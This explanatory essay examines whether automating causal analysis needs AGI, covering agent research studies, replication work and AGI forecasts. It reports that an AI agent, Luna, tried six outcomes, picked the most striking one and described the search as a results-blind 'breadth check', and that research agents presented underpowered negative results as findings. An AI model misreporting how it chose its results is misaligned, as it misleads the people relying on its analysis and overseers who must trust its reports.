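In one example, Luna analyzed surveys from 46 countries for an imaginary think tank that favors immigration. It reported that people in countries with more immigrants were less likely to hold the government responsible for supporting the unemployed (p = 0.0123). This result did not suit the client, but the log shows that Luna had tried six outcomes and picked this one because "it has the clearest negative estimate". Luna described trying the others as a "breadth check" that was not driven by the results.

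The copies, however, chose this analysis in 79 of 500 subsets where it looked good and in only 32 of 500 where it didn't, so *a*₁ is 0.158 and *a*₀ is 0.064. Luna's way of choosing had overstated the evidence by a factor of 2.4, but the result is still significant, with a corrected p-value of about 0.030.

Even the corrected figure doesn't show that immigration reduces support for welfare. Countries with many immigrants differ from the rest in other ways that could affect attitudes. The correction removes the advantage of picking a lucky result, but it can't remove a confounder that is present in every subset.

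Selective choices can also get past a careful reviewer. Gunsilius and colleagues gave Luna the data from David Card and Alan Krueger's study of a minimum-wage increase in New Jersey, which surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and neighboring Pennsylvania. Luna found that the increase had added about three jobs per restaurant, with p = 0.025. The correction raised the p-value to 0.043, with an upper limit of 0.052, so the result may not be significant. Yet two stronger models that reviewed the copies' analyses judged up to 99.5% of them methodologically sound. Each analysis was defensible by itself, so a reviewer who saw only one would have had little to object to.

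Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no sign of selection on the restaurant data. In one run it declined to lead with the strongest result because it had already looked at about 30 results. But it mentioned the original study in 18.7% of its logs, and it found significant effects in 74% of the simulated data sets that contained none.

The correction makes real effects harder to detect. When Gunsilius and colleagues added an effect that a test chosen in advance would find 79% of the time, the corrected test found it only 50% of the time. The method also requires hundreds of extra runs per analysis and relies on the agent to report truthfully what it did. It doesn't cover data in which one observation depends on the last, such as daily share prices.

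Committing to one analysis beforehand avoids these problems. APE's agents do something similar by saving a timestamped research plan before the analysis, according to SourcePulse's *ape-papers by SocialCatalystLab*. The plan helps only if the agent writes it before exploring the data and makes it specific enough to leave little choice. Gunsilius and colleagues prefer to correct the result afterwards because a fixed plan sacrifices the flexibility that makes agents useful.

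### When the agent can run its own experiments

Policy researchers usually have to work with existing data, whereas AI researchers can change how a model is trained and measure what happens. Someone on the physics forum told FallenApple that access to experiments was the only obstacle to automating causal analysis. If that were true, agents should excel at AI research.

AI agents excel at some research tasks, namely those whose results a program can score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which agents beat human experts at improving the training of a small language model and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. However, much research also involves deciding what would count as an answer.

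Kirgis and colleagues tested that kind of work using the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each question and write a paper. Those researchers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

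Both rejected the paper, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas closely resembled those of the human researchers. But they tested these ideas on small data sets, some of them synthetic, and presented the negative results as findings even though the tests were too weak to support a conclusion. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent. They also ignored the length limit.

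The authors knew that a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample. But the agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which also never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex on one of the two questions, failed in nearly all the same ways.

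Other AI systems have had papers accepted after blind peer review, including one at the main meeting of a language-technology conference in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated.

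These failures are stronger evidence that causal analysis needs AGI than low scores on written questions are. The agents could run experiments and correct their code, but they didn't recognize when an experiment was too weak to answer the question. Still, some of the failures look fixable without general intelligence. A harness could show an agent how much time and money it has left, or reject a paper that is too long. The failure to recognize weak evidence may be harder to fix, although statisticians have standard calculations for how much data a test needs.

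### A mechanism confirmed in the laboratory

An agent that can't carry out a good study alone may still supply the idea for one. In 2025 a team led by José Penadés at Imperial College London tested this with Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. The team asked it about pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs, which travel between bacteria in a protein shell, much as a virus does. Identical cf-PICIs are found in very different species, although a virus that infects bacteria can usually enter only a few kinds.

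The team had already found the explanation in the laboratory but had not published it. A cf-PICI builds its own shell but takes its tail from a virus, and the tail determines which bacteria it can enter. It can reach different species by using tails from different viruses. The AI co-scientist ranked this explanation first after two days.

The experiments came before the system's suggestion, so it can't have influenced them. But part of the answer was already in a paper the system had access to, in which the team reported in 2023 that cf-PICIs take tails from viruses. The system still had to infer that this could explain the spread between species. A system well short of AGI can therefore propose a correct causal mechanism that it has not read about. However, people had found and clearly stated the puzzle, and one success doesn't show how often the system's top hypothesis is wrong.

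### Is checking now the constraint?

In his May essay "Verification is the new bottleneck", Cunningham (2026) argues that researchers used to check their work as they produced it, because writing the code forced them to understand it, and that agents have separated producing work from checking it. Claude Code once took about three and a half hours to choose a topic, collect data and write a paper on the legalization of cannabis. On another occasion, his code was comparing places at a single point in time instead of comparing how they had changed, and Claude Code confidently misdiagnosed the error. He noticed only because he knew that two of the methods should have given the same answer.

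AI agents can do some of the work of checking published research. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the analysis code for 48 social science papers whose results people had already reproduced. The three best agents found an effect in the published direction more than 85% of the time, and within the original 95% interval more than 70% of the time. In an earlier comparison led by the economist Abel Brodeur, AI-led teams reproduced only 37% of results and found fewer errors than teams with human experts. The two studies used different papers and rules, so the difference is only a rough sign of progress.

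The blog post *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) predicts that agents will soon test published findings on a scale that was impractical before. A replication project that used to take years might take one graduate student a summer.

Reproducing a result confirms the calculation but not the assumptions behind it. If a study of a job program omits a confounder, a faithful copy will omit it too. For policy papers, checking now seems to be the constraint, and the hardest part of it to automate is finding out whether the causal graph was right. Independent experiments could help here, as in medicine, if testers compared the estimates of APE's agents with unpublished results from randomized trials.

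In open-ended AI research, agents are still limited by how well they do the research. Their AI reviewers identified many of the flaws early enough to fix them, and the agents had money left to run better experiments.

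## How researchers define the gap and when they expect it to close

AI agents can now complete a whole study, but they still miss confounders, report uncertainty ranges that are too narrow and run experiments too weak to answer their own questions. Researchers disagree about what these systems lack. An engineer could fill some of the suggested gaps by adding a program, a file of notes or some extra training. Only gaps that nobody could fill that way support the claim that automating causal analysis requires AGI.

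### A formal causal model

Pearl and Bareinboim think the missing part is a formal causal model, meaning a graph or set of equations that the system can consult, correct and reuse. A system that keeps its causal assumptions explicit in this way can apply them to new questions, which Pearl thought ChatGPT could not do in 2023.

Richens and Everitt proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that copes with a wide enough range of interventions must have learned a causal model in some form. Test scores can't refute this theorem, but it leaves open whether engineers have to build the causal model in as a separate component. An AI system without such a component could show that they don't by correctly predicting the results of new interventions in systems that nobody has written about. Lampinen and colleagues' small learner partly did this, but it had to try every variable first.

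Even if the component is necessary, adding it doesn't require AGI. It is ordinary software, like the identification programs that could have prevented most of the CausalDS agents' mistakes about when to abstain.

### Finding the mechanism

The CausalGame team thinks agents can already run the research process but fall short at discovering why things happen. MBZUAI warns that this problem gets worse as agents improve at running experiments, because an agent that mistakes correlation for causation will amplify its wrong conclusions more systematically.

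The team argues that better software around the model won't fix this. When it moved five models from a basic harness to a more capable one, their average survival rose from 60.5% to 67.4%, still short of the 75% needed to win. But both harnesses were general-purpose. Wu and Lu's harness, which makes the model list and test rival explanations, did better in the game than two ordinary harnesses running the same model. The right kind of harness may therefore supply some of the missing ability, at least in games like these.

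MBZUAI proposes training agents on automatically generated versions of the game. It says real progress should raise both the survival rate and the scores for causal explanation, because better searching alone could raise the survival rate. If such training worked and carried over to systems built differently, finding mechanisms would be a skill developers could teach separately.

The team's view that this skill is separate would be hard to defend if models became good at explaining mechanisms just by improving at everything else. ACED provides slight evidence of this, because GPT-6 Astra fixed and explained far more of the faulty systems than the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra was trained on similar problems.

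Among the suggested gaps, this one includes the best candidate for a task that needs general intelligence, which is thinking of a cause that appears in neither the data nor the instructions. A language model may have learned the relevant fact from its broad training data and still not check whether it matters in the case at hand. A routine that prompts the model to look for missing causes might help, and CausalGame's interference scenarios would be a good place to test it.

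### Tasks with no clear measure of success

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2024) divides work into easy and hard tasks. Boiling an egg counts as easy because the result is plain to see and depends on few things. Finding the cause of a persistent cough and choosing a treatment is hard because the right answer depends heavily on context and there is no objective record of successes from which a machine could learn. Acemoglu expects AI to learn hard tasks largely by imitating people, which would limit how far it can surpass them. He estimated that AI would raise American productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and by less than 0.53% after allowing for hard tasks.

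This is close to the argument by Hernán and colleagues that causal analysis of observational data lacks a metric. Acemoglu's example of diagnosing patients and choosing their treatment has only partly held up. On difficult published cases, Microsoft's diagnostic system was right more than twice as often as physicians who could look things up. But those cases have a confirmed diagnosis to check answers against, while for most patients there is still no confirmed right choice of treatment.

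Forecasting shows the same divide. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people at ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Most of these forecasters are specialized systems, and general models are about six months behind. Developers can check these forecasts against what happened, so they can tell which methods work. Alexander lists conditional forecasts as a remaining challenge, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Only one party wins, so nobody can observe what would have happened if the other had won.

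Even a perfect conditional forecast might not show whether a Democratic victory would contribute to a crash. If voters turn to the Democrats when the economy is already weakening, a crash is more likely in years when Democrats win, whether or not their victory has any effect.

Acemoglu's account would be wrong if a system with no outcomes to learn from made better judgments than professionals, as measured by outcomes that became known later. To test this, agents and specialists could each estimate a drug's effect from medical records before the results of a randomized trial are reported. When it is possible to measure success, developing the measure takes money and access more than intelligence. For example, software testers do it by breaking software on purpose, and medical researchers do it by using past trials. An AGI would also have nothing to learn from in tasks where success can't be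 measured.

### Local knowledge and memory

Huang and colleagues think agents mostly lack knowledge of the particular system, because diagnosis improved when OpsHarness kept notes, without any change to the language model. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that models lack basic learning abilities and that this holds back their productivity. He calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

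If written notes are enough, any company can start keeping them today, but developers may need a new kind of model if an agent has to learn as an employee does, by picking up things that nobody writes down. The OpsHarness results support using notes for recurring faults, but adding more old cases may not help with unfamiliar ones.

Researchers could help settle this by comparing an agent that has a complete set of notes with an engineer who has worked on the system for years. If the agent still did much worse on familiar faults, missing notes could not be the explanation. If an agent without notes did as well as the engineer, local knowledge would matter less than Huang and colleagues think.

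### Getting the same answer twice

Some researchers think the main problem is that agents succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. τ-bench (2024), a test from the software company Sierra, measures whether an agent can complete the same customer-service task every time. GPT-4o, then a leading model, had less than a 25% chance of completing a typical retail task eight times in a row. Newer models can still be inconsistent, as GPT-6 Luna was on RCAtlas.

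An average score of 70% can describe two different agents. One solves the same 70% of cases every time and never solves the rest. The other has a 70% chance of solving each case. If the second agent's errors were independent and each answer were simply right or wrong, running it 11 times and taking the majority answer would raise its accuracy to about 92%. Doing the same with the first agent would leave its accuracy at 70%.

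Voting needs only a short script, so it could fix this kind of inconsistency without AGI. It helps less with causal analysis when agents share a mistake. Most of the models in CausalDS got the irrigation question wrong in every run, so unreliability can't fully explain their failures. Voting also doesn't help much when the answers differ because each agent made a different defensible choice, as with the 15 estimates from the Brazilian data. The spread in such answers helps show how uncertain the result is.

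### The view that AGI has already arrived

Nvidia's Jensen Huang declared in 2026 that AGI exists. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued the same in *Nature* that February, in "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear". They argue that general intelligence requires breadth and sufficient depth across many fields, but not perfection or mastery of everything, since no person has either.

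Other insiders make weaker claims. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. It says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A comment published alongside it says the labs are "very close" to AI that surpasses the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

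If Chen and his colleagues are right, the systems with the gaps described above already have general intelligence. Waiting for AGI would not help, because it is already here and the work is still only partly automated. Their argument doesn't show whether a narrower system could have done the same causal analysis.

### What the surveys asked

Skeptics most often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). For its report on the future of the field, AAAI (2025) brought together 24 experienced researchers and surveyed 475 people. Of the respondents, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists weaknesses the panel identified, including long-term planning, continuous learning, memory of past episodes and causal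 reasoning. It also reports that over 60% of respondents thought human-like reasoning would need a symbolic component, meaning explicit rules and logic.

According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 67% of the respondents were from academia and 19% were from companies. The question was also about only one route to AGI, so a respondent could have answered "very unlikely" and still expected AGI within a few years by another method.

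The dates people give in surveys vary widely with the wording of the question. The research group AI Impacts asks AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks separately about "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than humans. Other forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts.

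| Who answered, and when | What they forecast | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% chance by 2116 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 |
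| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium Prize problem, or helps substantially, by 2040 | 60% chance |
| Metaculus forecasters, February 2026 | AGI, defined by four conditions | 50% chance by 2033 |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that did every task better than people could also do every occupation better, yet the second date is 69 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats the difference as one of several framing effects, and adds that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Respondents may have pictured a doctor's whole job when they read "occupation" and something narrower when they read "task". The same ambiguity affects any forecast about causal analysis, which can mean a single step or an analyst's entire role.

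Experts also disagree with one another. On the LEAP question about a Millennium Prize problem, a quarter of them put the chance at around 81% or higher and another quarter at around 30% or lower. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in its forecasts to such disagreement and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was once 50 years away and has since fallen sharply.

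### How forecasters have done so far

In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, produced by its AI, that solves the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. The median researcher in the December 2024 survey had expected this to happen about 28 years later than it did. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of predictions and found that the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

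Todd's forecasts were bolder than most but still underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027.

Some forecasts of AI progress were accurate or too fast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a different group, whose median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. The same group underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's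 pace, which they later revised to about 75%.

The underestimates matter less for causal analysis, because most of the capability forecasts that Todd found too slow concern mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. Someone who was too pessimistic about those fields may not be equally wrong about choosing confounders. Forecasts that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment were right. This is consistent with progress being fastest on what Acemoglu calls easy tasks, but it could also be because businesses are slow to adopt what already works.

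### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published its most aggressive forecast yet on November 10. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather use it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

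Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR found that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

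The 80% depends on an estimate of how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, and no comparison company exists to check it against. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. AI Futures Project's dates also change quickly. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

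Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation and around a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI that improves AI research could set off a long chain of further improvements without more computing power. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too thin. Kokotajlo expects that once AI research is fully automated, weaknesses such as needing too much data to learn will "melt away relatively quickly".

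### Why the date of AGI doesn't settle the question

If AGI and fully automated causal analysis both arrived in 2028, the shared cause could be general progress in AI, even if neither needed the other. Faster chips, better training methods and more investment bring both closer. Whether automating causal analysis requires AGI depends on what would happen if developers tried to do it without building a general system. A forecast that assumes they will build one provides no evidence about that case.

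If a system that clearly fell short of AGI automated causal analysis in these fields before AGI arrived, that would disprove the claim that the work requires AGI. AGI arriving first and then doing the work would not prove the claim, because a narrower system might have been able to do it if someone had built one.

The forecast by Lifland and colleagues points toward the first case. They expect machines to take over AI research before surpassing experts at everything else, and much of AI research is working out why a change in training made a model better or worse. A defender of the claim could answer that a superhuman AI researcher would be capable enough to count as AGI already. The forecast also wouldn't carry over directly to medicine or public policy, because an AI researcher can run another experiment the same afternoon and researchers in those fields usually can't.

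The date affects how much the question matters in practice. A hospital that waits for AGI instead of adopting narrower tools may go without them for only a year or two if Kokotajlo is right, but would go without them for 14 years if full automation comes in 2040.
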